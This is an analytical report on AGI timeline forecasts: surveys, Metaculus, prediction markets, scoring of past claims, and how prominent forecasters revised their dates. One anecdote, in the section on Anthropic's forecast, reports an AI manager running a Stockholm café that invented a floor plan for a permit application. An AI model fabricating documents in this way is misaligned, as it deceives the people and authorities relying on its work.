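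*Introducing LEAP* also concludes that the heads of AI companies expect much faster progress than the panel does. It quotes Dario Amodei's statement from January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman said that month that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term. The panel's later median of 2050 fits the paper's conclusion, and only very large differences in definitions could fully explain a gap of more than twenty years.

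The details make this comparison less clear. The institute summarises the leaders as expecting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, but it quotes Demis Hassabis as saying "maybe in the next five to 10 years" in August 2025, which would mean 2030 to 2035. It also lists as a prediction Amodei's remark that AI "could" raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, and contrasts this with the panel's median forecast of 2% growth in white-collar jobs by 2030. Amodei may have been describing a serious risk rather than making a prediction, in which case he and the panel could disagree less than they appear to.

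The gap doesn't seem to be simply between insiders and outsiders. The institute compared its groups of experts in 408 ways and found statistically significant differences in 32 of them, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Industry panellists made much the same forecasts as economists. But only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for one of five leading AI companies, so a distinctive view inside those companies would be hard to detect.

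LEAP has since started asking what would happen if AI progress were slow or rapid. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, for example, the median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Readers can combine these forecasts with their own timelines, which is harder to do with an interview in which the guest doesn't separate dates from consequences.

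### What Metaculus counts as AGI

Metaculus uses a list of tests instead of a general definition. The easier of its two main AGI questions is about a "weakly general" system. A single system has to pass a Turing test, in which it convinces judges in conversation that it is human, and score at least 90% on language puzzles that need common sense. It also has to beat three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and learn to explore every room of the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play.

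The harder question requires a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine. The system must also answer exam questions across many subjects, solve interview-level programming problems and, given a suitable robot body, assemble a detailed model of a 1979 Ferrari from written instructions.

These rules are far easier to check than "AGI", but they may not measure what people care about. A system could transform office work and scientific research without being able to assemble the Ferrari, or pass every test and still be too unreliable to hold down a job. Companies may also never attempt some of the tests, because they have no reason to spend money on an Atari game. The rules for the harder question therefore also accept a credible statement from the developers that their system could meet the criteria. This makes the question easier to resolve,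 but it relies partly on the people whose claims it was supposed to test.

Forecasters on Metaculus give a full probability distribution over dates. The site averages everyone's latest forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. Under its published formula, the *n*th forecast, counting from the oldest, gets a weight proportional to *e*^√*n*. With 1,600 forecasters, the newest 55 or so hold about half of the total weight, and a forecast halfway down the list has almost none.

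The formula keeps the community forecast from becoming outdated, which is the main weakness of the researcher survey. But it also lets a few dozen people move the date considerably in a week, whether they are reacting to a new model or to something Altman said.

Metaculus scores people with a rule that rewards them for giving their true probability. The Brier score, a common rule of this kind, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a score of

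*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. If a forecaster believes 60% but says 90% to sound bold, the expected score rises from 0.24 to 0.33. Metaculus uses a logarithmic rule with the same property. A podcast guest faces no such penalty, and a bold claim may get more attention.

AGI questions can't be scored until they resolve, which could be after many of the forecasters have lost interest. Until then, people have to judge forecasters by their record on shorter-term questions, which may reveal little about the accuracy of their AGI forecasts. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later.

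### What an AGI contract pays for

Traders on a prediction market forecast the outcome defined in the contract. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, have both listed contracts on whether OpenAI will announce by a given date that it has achieved AGI. Such an announcement is fairly easy to check, but the price depends on what the company says as well as what its systems can do.

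Suppose traders think there is a 20% chance that OpenAI will have AGI by the deadline. If it does, they give it a 50% chance of announcing the fact in time. If it doesn't, they think there is a 10% chance that it will announce AGI anyway. The contract should cost about 18 cents:

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

If traders then decide that an upcoming share sale has raised the chance of a premature announcement from 10% to 30%, the price rises to 34 cents, almost double what it was, although nobody has changed their mind about the technology.

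The wording of the announcement could also matter. For example, the contract's exact rules would determine whether Greg Brockman's personal belief that OpenAI had reached AGI counts as a company announcement.

Manifold uses play money. Anyone can write a question there, and the person who writes it usually decides the outcome, so two markets with "AGI" in the title may be about quite different things. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* (2026) collects odds from Manifold and Metaculus under short labels. In June 2026 it showed a 32% chance of AGI before 2028, 55% before 2030 and 72% before 2035.

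The forecasting sites gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2039. LEAP's experts, asked around the same time, gave about a 20% chance by 2039, counting the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Some of the gap comes from LEAP's demanding definition and its requirement that a majority of its panel agree, so not all of it reflects optimism on the forecasting sites. With a gap this large, "forecasters think" means very little unless the writer says which forecasters and which question.

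AI Digest also showed a 78% chance of AGI before 2040, lower than the 80% before 2039. That cannot be right if both questions use the same definition, since anything that happens before 2039 also happens before 2040. Traders would normally correct such an error. If these were dollar contracts, someone could buy "yes" on 2040 for 78 cents and "no" on 2039 for 20 cents, spending 98 cents for a guaranteed return of at least a dollar. But the money might be tied up for more than thirteen years, and a two-cent profit over that time is about 0.15% a year, less than a savings account pays.

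The same problem affects the price of a single contract. Suppose a trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere. A dollar paid in ten years is then worth about 61 cents today (1/1.05¹⁰). If the trader thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within that time, "yes" and "no" are each worth buying only below about 31 cents. "No" costs less than 31 cents only when "yes" costs more than 69, so the trader does better by staying out of the market when "yes" is priced between 31 and 69 cents.

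Distant, unlikely events are especially easy to overprice. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance should bet against it only if "yes" costs more than about 45 cents. Enthusiasts could therefore hold the price at 30 or 40 cents, and sceptics would have no financial reason to correct them. The distortion is much smaller for a contract that ends next month. It also shrinks if the market pays interest on money tied up in bets, as Kalshi began to do in 2024. If traders then earn only 2% a year less than they would from another investment, the range of prices at which someone with a 50% estimate stays out narrows to 41–59 cents.

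Prediction markets on AGI are also hard to interpret because AGI could change what the winnings are worth. People who think AGI would make everyone rich, or kill them, have little reason to tie up money in a bet that pays out when it arrives.

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) judged forecasters in polls by their Brier scores and traders in markets by their earnings. Earnings depend partly on finding people who are wrong and willing to bet, so a good forecaster can earn very little in a market that is already accurate. The table compares the main ways of getting a forecast date.

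| Method | What counts as AGI | How the probability appears | Incentive | Speed of update | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | The speaker's own idea, often unstated | Often missing, or in words such as "likely" | Reputation, sometimes mixed with a need to attract investors or staff | Immediate | None, unless someone operationalises the claim |
| Survey by Grace and colleagues | Machines that can do every task, or every occupation | Three points per person, combined into one curve | Payment for taking part, whatever the answer | A year or more between waves, plus the wait for results | No individual scores |
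| LEAP expert panel | Beating a 90th-percentile professional at most non-physical work, at limited cost | A chance of arrival before 2100, with dates that assume it arrives | A record of each person's accuracy | About once a month, though AGI is not in every wave | Against outcomes where possible; a majority of panellists decides about AGI |
| Metaculus | A list of specific tests | A distribution over dates, weighted towards recent forecasts | Points and rankings | Whenever forecasters return to the question | A logarithmic score once the question resolves |
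| Prediction market | Whatever the contract says, sometimes a company's announcement | A price, distorted when money is tied up for years | Profit, in real or play money | Within minutes | Earnings |

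## How accurate have public timeline claims been?

Nobody scores timeline claims when they are made in interviews, so checking their accuracy means collecting old claims, deciding what each speaker meant and comparing that with what happened. Researchers and hobbyists have done this several times, with mixed results. Widely quoted people have mostly expected too much too soon, but in 2025 and 2026 AI also advanced faster than several careful forecasts predicted. Most claims about human-level AI itself can't be judged yet because their dates haven't passed.

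### Predictions since 1950

By 2012, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had found 257 predictions about AI in a literature search on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Of these, 95 gave some idea of when AI would match people. The cleaned version, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, has 65 predictions. It leaves out duplicates, survey results that had been counted as one person's view, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and it adds a few predictions that the original search missed.

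Few of the speakers gave odds, so AI Impacts had to interpret their statements. It took a claim that AI will not be here by 2080 to mean that AI is less likely than not until then, and a claim that AI will come in about 2045 to mean that it becomes more likely than not in that year. Speakers implied that human-level AI was unlikely until a median year of 2033 and likely from a median year of 2037, so it is too early to say whether the typical speaker was right.

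The earliest predictions were inaccurate. All six made before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away. The median for the whole collection was 30 years, and the probability of all six falling below it by chance is about 1.6%. Later predictions show little trend in how far away people expected human-level AI to be, but most were made within twenty years of one another, which left little time for a trend to appear.

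Differences between groups are larger. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for people who work specifically on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. The median was 2030 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else, but each of those groups had only six people.

AI Impacts also compared the public statements with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys produced later dates and the rest produced roughly the same dates. Overall, the survey dates were about a decade later. In one survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2062, compared with 2051 for AI researchers in the archive. The true gap may be larger because the archive can record a later date than the speaker expects. If an interviewer asks whether AI will exist by 2060 and the guest says yes, the archive records 2060, even if the guest expects it in 2030.

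### The twenty-year cluster

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed the original 95 predictions and found that about a third put AI 16 to 25 years away, including 21 of the 62 they labelled as expert and 13 of the 33 they labelled as non-expert. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting AI, and that newer predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones.

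One explanation for the cluster of predictions around twenty years out is that this is soon enough to make a speaker's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their career. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the speaker's expected death, so they did not support another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

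The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the column that Armstrong and Sotala used to identify experts recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and "expert authority" was one of the options. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and several others were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

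Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. The share that put AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% for AGI researchers, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The predictions still cluster in that range, but mostly among AGI researchers and futurists. Some expertise may well help, then, although these figures can't show whose dates will prove right.

The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Until human-level AI arrives, every prediction whose date has passed counts as a failure. Suppose AI will arrive in ten years, and nineteen people each name a different year from one to nineteen years away. Their average is exactly right, but after five years, five of the predictions will have come due, and all five will have been too early.

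Many twenty-year predictions are only now reaching their target dates. Someone who said "twenty years" in 2007 was predicting 2027, the year in which Daniel Kokotajlo thinks AI will more likely than not take over AI research. If he is right, that guess will have been a good one, even though it looked like a cliché in 2012.

### The bold claims of 2025

Claims about the next year or two can be checked sooner. Jessica Taylor (jessicata) scores old predictions and gathers new ones every year on the forum LessWrong. She prefers specific claims, especially about the near future, and calls her collection a convenience sample.

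Taylor's latest review covers eleven predictions about 2025. She judged one correct, one partly correct and nine wrong or probably wrong. Eight of those nine overestimated AI progress. Elon Musk, for example, had said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Another person expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but the best result was about 37%. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, correctly predicted that no system would manage more than four of a list of hard tasks. The one prediction that underestimated progress was Taylor's own. In 2023 she doubted that AI would master a certain kind of word puzzle by 2025, and it did.

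Marking predictions true or false treats very different errors alike. One person expected a freely available model as good as OpenAI's o3 by the third quarter of 2025, and it arrived in the fourth. Another gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year, and none did. Predictions made with 60% confidence should fail four times in ten, so one miss is little evidence of poor forecasting.

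Some of the claims that Taylor collected about 2026 have been more accurate. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, said models would work on their own for an eight-hour day by the middle of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of software tasks that take a person twelve hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The claim was therefore right on the usual measure, which requires only a 50% success rate.

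### Did AI write 90% of the code?

The hardest claim to score in Taylor's review is Dario Amodei's. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months", or by September at the latest. He added that AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code within a year. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it.

Taylor judged the claim "false in the relevant sense" because she doesn't consider the number of lines relevant. One reader replied that lines are the natural way to measure an amount of code. Another comment suggested counting only code that large technology companies merge into their shared codebases, since a short script can generate any number of lines.

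If Amodei meant all the code in the world, he was far off. When The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, it gave an F and estimated that AI wrote 20 to 25% of the code that went into use. A chatbot's reading of industry surveys isn't strong evidence, but the estimate would have to be much too low for the prediction to be right.

Ryan Greenblatt read the claim more generously, as being about Anthropic alone. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he estimated that in October 2025 AI wrote about 50% of the code the company merged. His estimate was closer to 90% if he counted all useful code, including scripts that someone runs once and deletes.

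Amodei disagreed, putting the share at "70, 80, 90%" in September. The following month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, "not uniformly". Greenblatt thinks incentives influenced what Amodei said, since a correct prediction reflects well on him and fast progress reflects well on Anthropic. Greenblatt also thinks people often misquote Amodei, usually by dropping the "may" from the second half of the prediction.

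Greenblatt expected the 90% mark to take 9 to 15 months from the original statement, so until June 2026 at the latest. That may also have been too early. Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that by January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, had not written any code himself for more than two months. But Cherny is not a typical engineer, and across the whole company, Anthropic says Claude wrote "more than 80%" of merged code in May 2026. That could include 90%, but Anthropic would probably have said so if it had reached that mark.

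Even if Amodei's prediction had come true on time, the number would have been a poor guide to how much AI was helping. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Yet the company put the overall speed-up to its research and development "well short of" twofold, according to METR (2026). METR suggests several possible reasons for such a gap, including that AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same job, and that people may use it to write things that were never worth writing before, sometimes just for fun.

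### Forecasts that were too slow

The record includes survey forecasts as well as bold public claims. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people for forecasts about 2025, and Epoch AI later checked the 421 responses. Everyone answered the same questions, so the results don't depend on whose predictions were memorable.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
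| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: professional security challenges | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
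| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Half of the survey respondents expected human-level AI by 2030, yet their median revenue forecast was only about half of what the companies achieved. Some of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic was closer to $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still less than the actual revenue.

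They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from biological, chemical and nuclear misuse to "high". Some had argued that the company would be reluctant to report such a danger, but it did raise the rating. They expected far more public concern than there was, so the same people can evidently underestimate how fast the technology advances while overestimating how fast society reacts to it.

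Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, published new forecasts in mid-January 2026, including one for where METR's measure of task length for software would stand at the end of the year. By early March that figure already looked much too low, she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

She had also named an easier and a harder task for each of five kinds of activity, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier one by the end of the year and a 20% chance of managing the harder one. On 13 August she reviewed all ten on Planned Obsolescence. AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably also made a passable interactive story. She couldn't establish whether it had organised a child's birthday party, and it couldn't quite make four-minute films with a coherent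 plot.

AI had come close to doing one of the harder tasks, writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal. AI agents had solved more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that they still couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. She counts the prediction as beaten "in spirit". AI was still far from being able to plan a whole wedding.

Cotra's impression was that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the number of tasks completed isn't enough to show this. If AI had a constant monthly chance of becoming able to do each task, her odds implied that it would manage about four of the ten by mid-August, and it managed three or four. If progress sped up through the year, her odds would imply fewer by then, so her forecast may still have been a little slow. The clear surprises were in software and mathematics.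 Cotra points out that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, also misjudged AI's progress in mathematics. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode recorded on 3 July 2026, he recalled once thinking that a "real renaissance in AI mathematics" might be close, but said that this had not happened, "at least not yet". An OpenAI model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry that May, but he considered the result ambiguous evidence about AGI and was slightly surprised that AI hadn't achieved more.

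Within six weeks Cotra was counting dozens of solved problems, and the famous open problem that Todd describes was solved in September. Wiblin's remark wasn't false, because he had said "not yet", and he did expect AI to become superhuman at mathematics. But his original hunch had no deadline, so there was no right time to score it, and anyone who had marked it as a failure in July would have had to change the mark by autumn.

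### A goal that OpenAI says it met

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. It announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), on 6 September, that it had met the goal. This is one of the few dated claims that an AI company has been able to say came true on time.

The company defined the goal, took the measurements and announced the result, so its announcement is weaker evidence than a forecast that outsiders score. By "intern" it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The post reports that in the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This fits the definition, which includes human direction, but someone who imagined an assistant that works alone would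 have called the goal unmet.

The next deadline, for automating AI research itself, is still March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that at the time of the announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also published a warning about the dangers of this acceleration and called for companies to slow down.

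### Anthropic's forecast, with months to go

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 has not yet failed. Under Greenblatt's test, it has until July 2027. The formal version the company sent to the US government, Anthropic (2025), is looser still, with powerful AI possible "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Nothing before the end of 2027 could contradict that wording and, strictly speaking, nothing afterwards could either.

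Anthropic's blog version lists four properties, so readers can check how much of the forecast has come true by December 2026.

**Nobel-level intellect in most disciplines.** AI has reached this level in mathematics, or is very close, given the open problems it has solved. It is undecided whether AI has reached it across most disciplines, including biology and engineering. One of Taylor's readers notes that the property is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic describes work that lasts hours, days or weeks, but Nobel-winning discoveries usually take years.

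The prediction that AI would use every interface a person has for digital work has largely come true. AI handles text, sound, images, a mouse and a keyboard, and by the end of 2025 it completed almost three quarters of the simple computer tasks on OSWorld. Generating long, coherent video was still a weak point in August.

**Independent work on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks.** AI can do this for hours, and sometimes for the equivalent of a few days, but no one has shown it doing so for weeks. Wiblin describes a test in which models had to do a month of office work, and the best one fully completed a task only about 3% of the time. He also describes an AI manager running a café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but it invented a floor plan for a permit application and spent most of its $18,000 in two months. Its performance fell short of Anthropic's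 promise of something "much like a highly capable employee".

Anthropic didn't specify how well AI must control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools. Ordinary software has controlled such machines for decades, so a model that can send them commands already meets the description. If Anthropic meant that AI could run a laboratory as well as an experienced technician, whether it can is undecided.

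The interim milestones that Greenblatt set out for Redwood Research are more useful than a list of properties for judging whether AI is on course to gain the properties it still lacks.

| Date | What the schedule requires inside an AI company | Public evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes a day's work | Anthropic researchers put their own output at about 4 times; a new model, Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours on METR's tests | Met, or nearly |
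| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; AI usually completes two weeks' work | 76% success on Anthropic's most open-ended tasks, but no result for two-week tasks | Undecided |
| September 2026 | 5 times as fast; AI usually completes work that takes many months | OpenAI claims tasks of a few days, under human direction | Unmet |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | OpenAI's agents still needed "significant human steering" in September | Unmet so far |

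The figure of 4 times is the median guess of 130 employees, and Anthropic thinks it is too high. Halving 16 hours, as Greenblatt does for work inside a company, gives one working day. That meets the March milestone exactly but falls well short of June's.

Greenblatt's own forecast was also wrong, but he underestimated progress. He expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March milestone, with engineers about 1.75 times as fast and AI close to completing day-long tasks. AI reached that level by about the middle of the year at the latest. From the summer on, however, progress was too slow for Anthropic's forecast. Because the June milestone is undecided, it is unclear whether he should raise his estimate from 6% to 15%, as he had promised to do if the fast schedule held until then.

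None of this rules out a sudden jump in the first half of 2027, or a system that a company is keeping private. Anthropic never agreed to the milestones, but it published none of its own. Publishing some would have made such an important forecast much easier to judge.

### Who gets quoted

The claims in these reviews are a biased sample of what people who know about AI believe, because people with surprising news have more reason to make public predictions. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) notes that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to go into AI research, so the field itself may also lean optimistic. Taylor similarly cautions about her own results that people who make notable predictions about next year are disproportionately those who expect it to be impressive.

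The sample of public predictions is further biased by which ones people remember. Herbert Simon's failed prediction from 1965 is still famous, but far fewer people remember Donald Michie's 1970s survey, in which 67 computing and AI researchers were, in the words of AI Impacts, "not especially optimistic". Anyone who judges that generation by its best-known quotations will think the whole field was overconfident.

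Cautious speakers are also less likely to be proved wrong in the short run. Taylor's list for 2025 includes the view of Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher, that AGI is "still decades away or longer", which she filed under 2045. Ng's claim can fail early only if AGI arrives, in which case everyone who said "decades" would be wrong at the same time. Musk's predicted dates, by contrast, pass every year or so, and each one adds a failure to the optimists' record.

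One of Taylor's readers proposed a program that would automatically gather and score every prediction by the hundred most influential AI commentators. This would stop the scorer from picking favourites, but it would still miss people who kept their forecasts to themselves.

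## How do speakers revise their dates, and does the press report it correctly?

Many of the people quoted most often have given several dates over the years, and a listener can learn more from how those dates move than from any one of them. A simple way to measure the movement is to divide the change in the predicted date by the time that passed between the two statements:

slope = (new date − old date) ÷ time between the statements.

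A slope of 0 means the speaker's date didn't change. A slope of 1 means it moved one year later for every year that passed, so the milestone stayed the same distance away, which is called a rolling horizon. A slope between 0 and 1 means the date moved later but the milestone still got closer, and a slope above 1 means the milestone got further away. A negative slope means the speaker moved the date earlier.

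The mathematician I. J. Good provides an early example of a series of dates. Muehlhauser (2016), who went back to the original sources of many old AI predictions, found that in 1962 Good guessed that an "explosive" improvement in machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. His date had moved 16 years later in 8 years, a slope of 2. But Good had also guessed in 1959 that it would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which points to about 1979. Measured from that guess, the slope is only 1.4, so with this few statements the result depends heavily on the starting point.

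### Why honest dates slip

Some slippage is normal even for a careful forecaster. If someone thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, then until it arrives, their median date stays the same number of years away. It therefore moves one year later each year, giving a slope of exactly 1.

The slope can be higher still. The invented forecaster in the report's first table had a median in 2033, with a 25% chance that AGI would arrive in 2027 or 2028. Suppose those two years pass without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else. The new median splits the remaining 75% in half, so it falls where the old table reached 62.5%, in the autumn of 2039. The date has moved about six years in two, a slope of 3, even though the forecaster has not changed their mind about anything. If AGI had arrived in 2028, there would be no later statement to compare, so people can only check records in which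 AGI did not arrive in the early years.

A rolling horizon hurts a speaker's credibility much more if the speaker was confident each time. Almost every year from 2015 to 2025, Elon Musk said that fully self-driving Teslas were about a year away or would arrive by the end of the year. If he meant an 80% chance each time, the chance of ten misses in a row was about one in ten million. If he meant 25%, it was about 6%. Those predictions were about cars, though, and his failed 2024 claim about AI is only one statement, so it can't show how his AI dates move over time.

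### Kokotajlo and Lifland

Daniel Kokotajlo's predicted dates for AGI are unusually well documented. His colleague Eli Lifland compiled them for AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, mostly from Kokotajlo's public statements. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Where Kokotajlo gave only a year, Lifland assumed mid-year.

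| Date of statement | Median date for AGI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 52 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 9.6 |
| August 2021 | 2029 | 7.9 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4.5 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2.4 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | 3.4 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 4.4 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 4.9 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 3.2 |

His median stayed at 2027 for two years and then shifted later by three and a half years in twelve months. Between December 2022 and January 2026, it moved 3.45 years in 3.1 years, a slope of about 1.1, which looks like a rolling horizon even though the date didn't move steadily. Extending the period by three months, to April 2026, lowers the slope to about 0.6. Over the whole record the slope is steeply negative, because his median is now about 40 years earlier than it was in 2018.

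The oldest dates are rough. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and Lifland guessed that this meant a median of about 2070. Assuming a constant yearly chance, the median would be about 2061. The November 2020 date was for a "point of no return", which might come before AGI.

Kokotajlo gave clearer reasons for his recent changes than for his early ones. His median fell to 2027 in the year he joined OpenAI, and his only recorded comment is that his timelines had "shortened somewhat". In February 2025 he moved to 2028 because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who estimated when AI would master a set of research benchmarks and then added time for the gaps between benchmarks and real work. He suspected he found this convincing because AI companies were getting less out of pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. By November 2025 he thought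 events were moving somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*.

The evidence then began to point to earlier dates, and Kokotajlo and many other forecasters shortened their timelines. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. New models had kept up the fast growth in METR's measure of task length, so he cut his estimate of the measure's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

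Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he now thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person one year, instead of three. Cutting the task length to a third removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or six months at his new rate.

Kokotajlo's dates moved slightly earlier again later in the year. He and his colleagues also decided that their forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They had not previously settled whether to allow for a government slowdown, so the newest dates are not strictly comparable with the older ones. In the spring, Kokotajlo had put the coding milestone in mid-2028. In November, he told Dwarkesh Patel that fully automated AI research, a broader milestone, was slightly more likely than not in 2027.

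Lifland worked on the same scenario and the same models, but for years his dates moved in the opposite direction. His median was 2060 in 2021. It fell to 2050 in July 2022, after he and other forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress on two benchmarks, then to 2038 in January 2024 and 2031 in April 2025, partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. It rose to 2033 that July, after he and his colleagues corrected their model and he saw evidence that AI tools slowed some programmers down. In January 2026 it was the start of 2035, and in April he also moved it earlier, by about a year and a half.

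From July 2022 to January 2026, Lifland's forecast date moved earlier by about 4.4 years a year, while Kokotajlo's moved later by 1.1 years a year over nearly the same period. Their dates converged, from 23 years apart in 2022 to four years apart at the start of 2026, so someone following only one of them would have got the wrong idea about where informed opinion was heading. The gap has barely narrowed since, which both find troubling.

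### Legg's fixed date

For more than a decade, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given 2028 as his date for AGI. He used to publish a forecast at the end of each year. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (Shakirov, 2016) quotes the one from the end of 2011, a log-normal distribution (a lopsided curve) with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. In October 2023, Legg told Patel there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

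Legg's first 2028 is a mean and his second is a median. If he was counting from the end of 2011, his original curve has a median of about 2027, so his slope over the twelve years was a little under 0.1. By late 2023 the same curve would have had a median of about 2029, because the early years had passed without AGI. By keeping to 2028, he had in effect become slightly more optimistic.

Legg's consistency makes his forecast easy to check, but it doesn't show that he is right. His 2011 prediction of an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years was less clear, because people could disagree about whether any system in 2019 qualified.

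### Hassabis and the missing earlier dates

In October 2026, news outlets around the world reported that Demis Hassabis had cut his estimate for AGI from 3–5 years to 2–3. Both ranges come from a profile in the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) names the interviewer, Ben Cohen, and links to the profile. *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026) uses the same quotations without mentioning the newspaper, so a reader might think Hassabis had given the estimate twice.

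These outlets directly quote only the words "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer". They paraphrase the range, with differing confidence. Kanchwala writes that Hassabis "now expects" AGI in that time, while InternetUA writes that it "may" appear. InternetUA also still called Hassabis the head of Google DeepMind in October, although he had stepped down as chief executive in August, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

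The comparison with "three to five years" is accurate but selective. Kanchwala notes that other outlets cite longer estimates from earlier in 2026, and even earlier estimates are on record.

| Date of statement | Hassabis's estimate | Years implied | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | "probably three to five years away" | 2028–2030 | Early 2029 |
| Mid-2025 | "maybe 50% chance" in five to ten years | 2030–2035 | About 2033 |
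| February 2026 | "maybe in the next five to eight years" | 2031–2034 | Mid-2032 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take a year at most | 2029–2031 | Mid-2030 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 | Spring 2029 |

Hassabis gave the January 2025 estimate in an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, and the next one in The Big Interview. Business Today (2026) quotes his February estimate from a summit in India, and 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports the estimate he gave in June at Stanford's business school.

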